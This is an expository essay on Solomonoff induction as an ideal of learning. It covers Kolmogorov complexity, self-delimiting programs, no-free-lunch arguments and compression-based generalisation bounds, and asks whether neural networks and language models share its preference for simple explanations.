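# Solomonoff induction as an ideal of learning, and whether real learners approximate its preference for simple explanations

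## Learning from data and preferring simple explanations

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions about what comes next. No computer can carry it out exactly, but researchers use it as a standard for judging real learners. Some of them think neural networks work as well as they do because they prefer simple functions, much as Solomonoff induction prefers short programs.

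A short sequence shows the problem that Solomonoff induction addresses. Given the digits 0101, most people expect a 0 next, because the digits alternate. But the sequence 01011111… also starts with 0101, and its fifth digit is 1. Four tosses of a fair coin, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, also produce 0101 one time in sixteen. All three explanations are consistent with the four digits, so people must be relying on something besides the digits when they expect the alternation to continue. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any inductive problem, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, can be framed as continuing a sequence of past observations.

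David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked what justifies predicting the future from the past, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Logic alone can't justify this, because nature could change its course without contradiction; "the sun will not rise tomorrow" is an intelligible sentence. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that past patterns will continue since they usually have already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

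Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in 1955, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts. Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in which respect. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they disagree about the first emerald to turn up after t. The sequence 01011111… is a grue-like rival to alternation, with t falling after the fourth digit.

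### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes' rule

Probability theory requires us to state the extra assumption explicitly, as a prior probability, but it doesn't eliminate these problems.

A hypothesis, for present purposes, is anything that assigns probabilities to possible data. Its prior is the weight a learner gives it before seeing any data, and its likelihood is the probability that it assigns to the data that then arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the weight after seeing the data:

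$$p(H \mid E) = \frac{p(E \mid H)\,p(H)}{p(E)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $E$ is the evidence, and $p(E)$ is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to one. Suppose a learner considers only the three explanations of 0101 above, and starts out fairly sure that it is watching a coin:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 0101 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of 0 next |
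|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates forever | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0101, then only 1s | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/2 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.25, gives the posteriors. To predict, the learner averages the last column using the posteriors as weights, so the probability of a 0 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The four digits reduced the probability of the coin hypothesis from 80% to 20%, but alternation remained three times as probable as its grue-like rival, because both gave the data probability 1. A fifth digit of 0 would rule out that rival, but a longer list of hypotheses would have included another that departs from alternation at the sixth digit, and another at the seventh. At every stage, only the prior favours alternation over the rivals that remain.

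The usual penalty for scoring such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The learner above loses $-\log_2 0.7$, or about 0.51 bits, if the next digit is 0, and about 1.74 bits if it is 1. A forecaster who always says fifty-fifty loses exactly 1 bit per digit. Much of the theory relies on the fact that the losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. The learner gave 0101 a probability of 0.25, so its total loss over those four digits was 2 bits, compared with 4 for the fifty-fifty forecaster.

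The list of hypotheses matters as much as their weights. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the case of someone who draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, and who starts by treating every possible share of white balls as equally likely. After $n$ white balls in $N$ draws, the probability that the next is white is $(n+1)/(N+2)$. Ninety white balls in a hundred draws give 91/102, or about 0.89, which seems sensible. But the same formula predicts alternating digits poorly. After 0101, it gives the next digit, 0, a probability of 1/2. After 01010, it gives the next digit, 1, a probability of 3/7, which is worse than a coin flip. Even a million alternating digits would not help, because every hypothesis on Laplace's list treats the draws as independent, so none of them can represent alternation.

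A learner must choose which hypotheses to consider and how much prior weight to give each. Laplace's principle was to treat possibilities as equally probable unless there is a reason to favour one, but there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities, and different divisions give conflicting answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument from pure reason that would single out one prior. Solomonoff nevertheless proposed taking all programs as the hypotheses and giving shorter ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as a union of two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that is consistent with the observations and William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest. They suggest that it solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Whether it does depends a good deal on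 what counts as a program and what counts as a short one.

### Programs and universal machines

Alan Turing gave the standard definition of a mechanical procedure in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. A finite table of rules uses the current state and the symbol being read to determine which symbol to print, which way to move one square, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that prints the sequence above. In state 1, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it prints 010101… without end.

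A Turing machine is allowed unlimited tape and time, so the definition covers everything computable, including computations that no physical computer could finish. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any problem a mechanical procedure can solve, some Turing machine solves it. Under this thesis, using all programs as hypotheses includes every pattern that a mechanical rule could generate.

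One machine can imitate all the others because a table of rules is a finite piece of text, which can be written as a string of bits on a second machine's tape. The second machine repeatedly looks up the entry that matches the imitated machine's current state and symbol, carries it out, and records the new state. This second machine is a universal Turing machine. Its own rules never change, and it behaves like whichever machine the bits on its tape describe. An ordinary computer does the same thing when it runs an interpreter for a programming language. From here on, a program is a string of bits given to a universal machine, and the reference machine is the universal machine used to measure program lengths.

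### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on the reference machine. This length depends on which reference machine is chosen. Andrey Kolmogorov published the idea in 1965 and, when he learned of Solomonoff's work, acknowledged that Solomonoff had been first.

A program that prints a million alternating bits, 0101 and so on, needs an instruction to print "01" repeatedly and the number of repetitions, 500,000, which takes 19 bits to write in binary. In any ordinary programming language, the program is much shorter than its output.

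The other string records a million flips of a fair coin. One program for it is "print the following" and then the million bits. A counting argument shows that there is almost certainly no program much shorter than this. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits, but fewer than $2^{999{,}980}$ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^{20}$, about one in a million, can be shortened by more than 20 bits. $K$ distinguishes the random string from the alternating one, even though a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

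No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Suppose one did, and that it was a million bits long. We could add a short loop that goes through all strings in order until it finds one whose complexity exceeds two million bits, then prints it. The combined program would be barely more than a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds on $K$ are easy to get, though. If a compression program shrinks a file, the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs the original, so $K$ is at most their combined length. Any practical measurement of this kind of simplicity is either an upper bound on $K$ or a proxy for it.

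### Why a program must mark its own end

The ideal gives a program of $\ell$ bits the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance that $\ell$ fair coin flips would spell out the program. Solomonoff's own prior for data is the chance that the reference machine produces output beginning with the data when coin flips supply its program.

If every string of bits counts as a program, the weights cannot serve as probabilities, because their total is infinite. The two strings of length 1 weigh 1/2 each, for a total of 1. The four strings of length 2 weigh 1/4 each, which adds another 1, and every further length adds 1 more.

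According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Leonid Levin and Péter Gács introduced the remedy in 1974, and Gregory Chaitin did so in 1975. They required programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. One way to do this, described in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), is to end every program with an END command that can appear nowhere else. Another is to change the machine. The self-delimiting machine in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) has no input tape and receives one symbol at a time, only when it needs one. When it stops, it has read only its program, so a longer string that begins with that program cannot itself be a program.

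When no program is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most one. The weight of a program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$, the probability that an infinite sequence of fair coin flips begins with that program. For the program 10, this is 1/4. No sequence can begin with two different programs, because one program would then be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities add up to at most one. This is Kraft's inequality, from 1949. For instance, the set {0, 10, 110} has a total weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

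The theory depends on programs being self-delimiting. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) shows that using a stop symbol is not always enough. If the machine also accepts the same program with padding after the end, and each padded version counts as a separate program, then proofs that use Kraft's inequality can fail. The standard definition of $K(x)$, given in *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), is therefore the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for $x$. This requirement adds a few bits, since a program that prints a million coin flips, for example, must also encode where they stop.

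### Neural networks

The learners that people build work very differently from Solomonoff induction. A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights (unrelated to the weights on programs). Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple fixed operation to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer's numbers are the output, perhaps a probability for each thing the photograph might show. With its weights fixed, the network computes one function from inputs to outputs, and changing the weights usually changes that function.

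Training usually begins with random weights. The computer runs some examples through the network, measures the loss (often log loss), and calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Many training runs add weight decay, which also pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step. The builders care about generalisation, which is accuracy on data the network was not trained on, but the gradient comes only from the training examples. A large network can usually fit those examples with many different settings of its weights, and the resulting functions can give different outputs for all other inputs, just as different rules can produce 0101 and then continue it differently.

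That procedure doesn't list programs or count their bits, so a claim that trained networks resemble Solomonoff induction would need evidence. There are three separate questions: what the ideal prescribes and what mathematicians can prove about its predictions, whether real networks resemble it by settling on functions with short programs, and whether any such resemblance explains why they generalise. Theorems about the ideal would hold even if no network resembled it. A network might favour functions that are simple by some other measure that has little to do with program length. Or it might favour short programs but generalise for another reason, such as an architecture that its designers had fitted to images.

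## Why a learner that can fit anything needs an inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. In the 0101 example, the inductive bias was the prior. A large neural network has no explicit prior, yet after training it gives one answer for each new input. A counting argument shows that the data alone can't determine that answer.

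### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. A function that fits these observations can take any of the $k$ values at each of the other $n-m$ inputs, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit. At any one unseen input, each value is given by exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions, because the other $n-m-1$ unseen inputs are still free. Counting the functions that fit therefore gives no reason to predict one value over another. This is the simplest of the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which began with the work of David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s.

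Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, so it wraps round from 18 to 0. A learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$. The data fit $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion), and for each possible value of $f(0)$, $19^{15}$ of those functions (about 15 quintillion) give that value.

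Most people would guess $f_1(x)=x$, which gives 0. But this cubic also fits:

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x \pmod{19}$$

The product of the three brackets is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ matches all three observations. Multiplied out, $f_2$ is $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, which predicts $f(0)=9$.

Whether $f_2$ seems to overfit depends on which class we consider it part of. A function overfits when it matches the observations only because it came from a class flexible enough to match almost anything. $f_2$ is one of 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and some of them will pass through any three points. A straight line that fits seems to deserve more confidence, because there are only 361 lines and most sets of three points don't lie on one. However, $f_2$ is also one of the 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$.

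The two cases are formally the same. Adding $(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ to every function on the 19 inputs pairs the functions off one to one and changes nothing at the three observed inputs. It turns $f_1$ into $f_2$ and the 361 lines into the 361 cubics. Any argument for $f_1$ that uses only the observations and the sizes of classes is then an equally good argument for $f_2$. The class of cubics looks contrived because its leading terms came from the data, but someone who had started with that class would have the same complaint about the lines. Preferring a low degree is not a safe general rule either. Ebtekar and colleagues point to the function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs, which is simple to describe but which low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

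A learner that starts with no preference among functions can memorize its observations but can't generalize from them. If its prior gives all $19^{19}$ functions the same weight, Bayes' rule removes the functions that conflict with the observations and leaves the rest equally probable. Every value of $f(0)$ then has probability 1/19, even after the learner has seen the function's values at the other 18 inputs. Trial and error has the same problem. If we draw random functions that fit the training data until one also passes a test on held-out inputs, that function is still random on all the inputs we haven't checked.

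### Learning the bias from experience

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument still applies if we justify preferring lines by their past success. Suppose a learner faces $N$ problems in turn and eventually sees the whole correct function for each. There are $k^n$ possible functions, so the series of problems is itself a function, from the problem's number to one of $k^n$ values. Among the possible series that match the first $m$ problems, equal numbers continue with each of the $k^n$ functions, so even after a million straight lines in a row, the next function is as open as it was at the start.

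They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the 19 values, and each day it survives only if its output equals that day's input. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right on those three. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will live through a fourth day with a new input, because selection can only amplify a bias that was there in the first generation.

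*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats a scientist who chooses among favourite algorithms, together with those algorithms, as one more learning algorithm to which the theorems apply. A learner needs some bias before it has any experience, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring whatever a short program can produce from the information the learner already has.

### A weaker conclusion than "all learners are equal"

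Wolpert concluded from his theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Their example is someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every guessing rule is right all three times in one of the histories, twice in three of them, once in another three, and never in the last. So every rule averages 50%, but only if all eight histories count equally. That weighting is the uniform prior again. Adopting it means assuming that past breakfasts carry no information about the next one, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it's up to Wolpert to justify that assumption.

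A weaker statement holds without the uniform average. Any algorithm that maps data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. In one textbook version, learners see at most half of the possible inputs, and for each learner there is a task on which its expected error is above 1/4 while some other learner makes no errors. Even the weaker statement depends on the details, because there can be free lunches if the standard of success is low enough, as Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction*.

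Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that states the user's assumptions. Bayes' rule, for example, gives no answer without a prior. We can justify such a method relative to its model by proving that it does nearly as well as the model allows. This is why it makes sense to prefer the hypothesis with the fewest training errors to the one with the most, whatever the no-free-lunch theorems imply about averages over all worlds.

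For neural networks, the weaker statement is enough. A fixed architecture and training procedure together define a map from data to functions, so they must have a bias that suits some situations and not others. The theorem doesn't imply that this bias is towards simplicity.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Until about 2016, a common explanation of why learners generalise was that their capacity is limited. The capacity of a class of functions is, roughly, how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If a class has low capacity relative to the number of examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error (the error rate on fresh examples from the same source) for every function in the class at once. Lines have lower capacity than cubics, for example, and one could hope that trained networks had lower capacity than their size suggested.

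Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the correct labels of training images with random ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and left the networks and the training settings as they were. These are the results for a network called Inception, which had about 1.65 million weights:

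| Training labels | Image cropping and weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | on | 100% | 89.05% |
| Correct | off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | off | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the correct labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million images given random labels from 1,000 categories.

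The argument against limited capacity uses random labels, for which every function has a true error of about 90%. If training could reach only a low-capacity class of functions, training error would have stayed close to true error, but it fell to zero. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that this also rules out the fallback explanation that the network can represent many functions but gradient training can reach only a few of them, since the same training reached both the useful function and one that memorised the random labels.

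More refined measures failed for related reasons. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels, so for these networks it is close to its maximum and the resulting bound is trivial. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for a run that generalised and one that didn't. The usual techniques for restraining a network didn't account for the difference either, since turning off cropping and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy by only about three points. The theorems about capacity still stand, but their conditions didn't hold for these networks, so something else had to explain the 85.75% test accuracy.

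### Excluding hypotheses or ranking them

A bias can be hard or soft. A hard bias restricts the hypothesis class, so a learner that considers only straight lines will never output a cubic. A soft bias keeps a rich class but ranks its members, so the learner uses a low-ranked hypothesis only when no higher-ranked one fits the data well enough. Zhang and colleagues' results count against a hard bias in large networks, but a soft bias could produce them.

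Suppose a learner's prior splits half its weight equally among the 361 lines and the other half equally among all $19^{19}$ functions. The three observations leave one line, with weight $0.5/361$, and one in $19^3 = 6{,}859$ of all functions, with a total weight of $0.5/6{,}859$. The line is therefore 19 times as probable as everything else together, and the learner predicts $f(0)=0$ with a probability of about 95%. If the third observation had been $f(11)=3$ instead, no line would fit, and all the weight would move to the other half of the prior. The learner would still fit the data perfectly, but at any new input it would give each value a probability of 1/19. A learner with this prior can fit any function, but it generalises only when the truth is a line and otherwise just memorises the data.

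Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn describe a full-scale example of the same thing. In 2020, Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov repeated the random-label experiments with Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method whose prior covers a huge range of functions but strongly favours smooth ones. The puzzle therefore isn't limited to neural networks.

The weakness of the soft bias is that its prediction depends on which functions it favours. If the 361 favoured functions had been the cubics $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, the same arithmetic would have given 95% to $f(0)=9$. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma. A small class protects against overfitting but may contain nothing that fits. A soft preference over a universal class always finds something that fits, but protects against overfitting only if the preference suits the problem.

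### A bound from description length

We can state that protection exactly using code lengths. From here on, $n$ is the number of training examples, which must be drawn independently from one source. Before seeing them, we fix a code that gives each hypothesis $h$ a self-delimiting string of $L(h)$ bits.

If a single hypothesis is chosen before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that its training error is misleadingly low. The chance that its true error exceeds its training error on $n$ examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

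A learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, though, so we need a guarantee that covers all the hypotheses at once. Let $d$ be the total chance of failure that we will accept, and allot each hypothesis the share $d \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the gap for that hypothesis. The chance that any of the guarantees fails is at most the sum of the shares, and by Kraft's inequality the weights $2^{-L(h)}$ sum to at most one, so the total is at most $d$. With probability at least $1-d$, then, every hypothesis satisfies

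$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 examples and $d = 0.01$, a hypothesis of 1,000 bits has a gap of about 0.059, so if it makes no training errors, its true error is almost certainly below 6%. At 1,000,000 bits the gap is about 1.86, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound stops being informative at roughly 288,500 bits, even for a hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly. Inception takes about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so a useful bound for a network like that requires a far shorter description of the function it computes.

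This bound can distinguish Zhang and colleagues' two cases because $L$ depends on the particular function that training found, whereas capacity is a property of the whole class of functions. By the same counting argument that showed random strings to be incompressible, a function that reproduces $n$ random labels from ten classes almost always needs about $n \log_2 10$ bits. The formula then allows a gap of at least 1.07 for any $n$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for memorised random labels, whichever code is used. A function that fits correct labels may have a short description, and therefore a smaller bound.

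*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why AI agents that do machine-learning research overfit their validation data so little. If everything an agent learns from those data would fit in a short message, the agent could have arrived at only a limited number of hypotheses.

### Bounds for language models

Calculating the formula's value for a real network requires a short description of that network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 used the size of a compressed network as its code length, and to a 2022 paper that introduced Solomonoff's prior. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They gave each model $h$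 a prior weight of at most $2^{-K(h)}$. Because nobody can compute $K$, they used an upper bound on it, the size of a compressed file plus the few extra bits needed to state that size. Log loss has no maximum, so they mixed a little uniform probability into every prediction to cap it.

They counted each whole document as one data point, so $n$ was small and they had to compress the model severely. They trained a version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, by adjusting only a small set of numbers that a fixed random recipe expanded into changes to the weights. The bound for this model was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 predicted held-out text far better, at 4.35 bits per token against the compressed model's 10.53, but its description was so long that its bound was 70.76, which is meaningless because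 it is worse than random guessing.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version that tolerates dependence between successive tokens. This let them count every token as a data point, and with a much larger $n$ they could use ordinary models, merely rounding each weight to a few bits after training:

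| Model | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts already in the data, averaged over those contexts. The bounds also get worse as the LLaMA2 models grow, although the larger models fit the text better. At two bits per weight, the largest model takes about 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term in its bound is about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the smallest.

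That trend probably reflects a wasteful code more than the functions themselves, because rounding the weights uses bits on every weight, even those that hold no information. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe the training run instead. The student model being described generates text samples from its own distribution, and a teacher model selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of selections can rebuild the final student, so the list is a complete description of it. A selection takes many bits only where the two models' predictions differ. For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the description takes about one bit per weight. At equal loss, larger models have shorter descriptions. The method gives the best current bounds for models with billions of weights, and these bounds tighten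 as the models grow.

Description length also tracks generalisation in smaller systems. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on growing portions of the data, added up the log loss on each new portion, and subtracted the final network's loss on the same data. The difference, called regret, had a correlation above 0.9 with generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Regret bounds a description length relative to a distribution that the training algorithm itself induces, so the correlation isn't direct evidence about program length. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studied language models adapted to grade answers and found tighter guarantees for adaptations with shorter descriptions. However, guarantees from held-out data were about the same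 for equally accurate adaptations whose description lengths differed a thousandfold. This suggests that a model can generalise without a short description, although having one makes generalisation provable from the training data.

### Which code to fix in advance

The derivation assumed only that someone fixed the code before seeing the data and that its lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. It did not assume that short strings describe simple things. One code could give the 361 lines strings of about ten bits and every other function about 82 bits. Another could give the ten-bit strings to the 361 cubics. The bound is equally valid for both, because only a few hypotheses can have short strings, so it's unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck, however strange they are.

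Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn conclude that compression bounds don't by themselves justify a preference for simple functions. The bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. This seems right about explanation, but the guarantee still holds. Once someone has fixed a code, trained a model and found it both accurate and short, the bound follows without any further assumption that the world is simple. The bound doesn't explain why a code chosen in advance should contain a short description of a function that predicts English text or recognises photographs, or why gradient training should find it.

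## How Solomonoff induction makes a prediction

Solomonoff used the programs of a universal machine as the code, and predicted with all of them together instead of selecting one.

### Feeding random bits to a machine

The reference machine reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time. In between, it can compute for as long as it needs to on a separate work tape, but it can't erase any of its output. It doesn't have to halt, so a program that prints 010101… forever is allowed, whereas the programs that define $K(x)$ print $x$ and halt.

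Suppose we write a program by flipping a fair coin to choose each bit. Most such programs print nothing of interest, but any given string has some chance of appearing. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the program's output begins with $x$.

To calculate it, we add up the programs that would do the job. A program is minimal for $x$ if its output begins with $x$ but would not do so without the program's last bit. Each program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits contributes its weight, $2^{-\ell(p)}$:

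$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ minimal for } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Counting only minimal programs avoids counting the same coin flips twice. If a 5-bit program prints $x$, then both of its 6-bit extensions do too, but they add nothing to the probability. This is the definition that Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, uses. The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

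The prediction is an ordinary conditional probability. Solomonoff induction discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. The probability that $a$ comes next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print $a$ next.

The preference for short programs comes from giving equal probability to all strings of coin flips of the same length. Rathmanner and Hutter show this with strings of some large length, say 100 bits. A 5-bit program begins $2^{95}$ of these strings and a 9-bit program begins only $2^{91}$, so the shorter program gets 16 times the weight. They regard this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, since it derives a preference for short descriptions from indifference between strings. The argument assumes that indifference should apply to the bits of a program. Applying it to the bits of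 the data instead would give the uniform prior, which makes learning impossible.

### A toy machine

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs for every string, so nobody can do the sum by hand. A toy machine with three kinds of program shows how the calculation works:

- "Repeat 01" takes 5 bits.
- "0101, then ones forever" takes 9 bits.
- "Copy literally" takes 3 bits, plus one for each bit of output. After the 3-bit instruction, the machine prints whatever bits it reads.

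After the data 0101, all three kinds of program are still in play. The copying program needs 3 + 4 = 7 bits to print 0101 and 8 bits to print either continuation. These are the weights, in units of 1/512:

| Program | Output begins 0101 | Output begins 01010 | Output begins 01011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 0101, then ones | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy literally | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 3 |

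The probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore 18/21, or about 0.86. After four more alternating digits, the sequence is 01010101. The program that switches to ones no longer fits, and copying takes 11 bits. In units of 1/4096, "repeat 01" has weight 128 and copying has weight 2. The probability that the next digit is 0 is now 129/130, or about 0.99.

The toy machine's predictions also adjust to unexpected data. If the data turn out to be 01011111, they rule out "repeat 01", "0101, then ones" has four times the weight of copying, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 9/10.

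These are the same three hypotheses as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, because copying random bits amounts to tossing a fair coin. Their weights are 1/32, 1/512 and 1/8. Scaled to add up to one, these are about 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79, close to the 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80 that the learner in that example started with. The program lengths now determine the priors, although the lengths in a toy machine are as much a matter of choice as the earlier priors were.

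The weights needed scaling because they add up to only 81/512. The other 84% of random inputs match none of the programs, and the toy machine prints nothing for them. On a universal machine, probability can be lost this way at any point, since a program might print 0101 and then compute forever without printing another digit. So $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$, which makes $M$ a semimeasure and not a true probability distribution. Solomonoff preferred to normalise, dividing the forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum at every step. For the toy machine, this changes only the forecast of the first digit.

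### The same prior as a Bayesian mixture

We can also build $M$ from a list of hypotheses with prior weights, where each hypothesis is a lower-semicomputable semimeasure. "Lower-semicomputable" means that some program can produce an endless series of rising estimates that converge on each probability, though we may never know how close the latest estimate is. This class includes every probability distribution that a program can compute.

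To see the equivalence, list all the machines that read and write as described above as $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that the output of $T_i$ begins with $x$ when we feed it coin flips. Sterkenburg explains that these functions $\nu_i$ are exactly the lower-semicomputable semimeasures.

Now take a universal machine that first reads a self-delimiting code for the number $i$, of $c_i$ bits, and then treats the rest of its input as $T_i$ would. Random flips spell out that code with probability $2^{-c_i}$. The remaining flips are still fair, so the output then begins with $x$ with probability $\nu_i(x)$. Adding up all the cases gives

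$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-c_i}\, \nu_i(x)$$

$M$ is a Bayesian mixture in which hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $w_i = 2^{-c_i}$. The ratio $M(xa)/M(x)$ is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

A sum over deterministic programs equals a mixture that includes random sources because a program can use part of its input as random bits. In the copying example, the 3-bit instruction is the hypothesis "fair coin", and the bits after it are the tosses. A program for a biased coin would likewise use part of its input to describe the bias and the rest as random bits.

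Many authors define the mixture with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that this agrees with the definition by random programs up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg shows that the functions $M$ defined by universal machines are exactly the mixtures over this class with computable weights.

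### Solomonoff and Levin

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) traces the idea to the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem could take the form "find an input that makes this machine produce this output". Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence was not a problem of that kind. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the start of the sequence and kept going, its continuation would be a reasonable guess. They got no further at the time, because many machines print the same start.

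Solomonoff outlined a prior based on program length in a 1960 report. The published version, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), offered four models of induction, one of them a Bayesian formulation with priors based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. He thought the four were probably equivalent but had not proved it, and the paper contained few rigorous results. Infinite sums also caused problems in his early formulas, and he handled these case by case.

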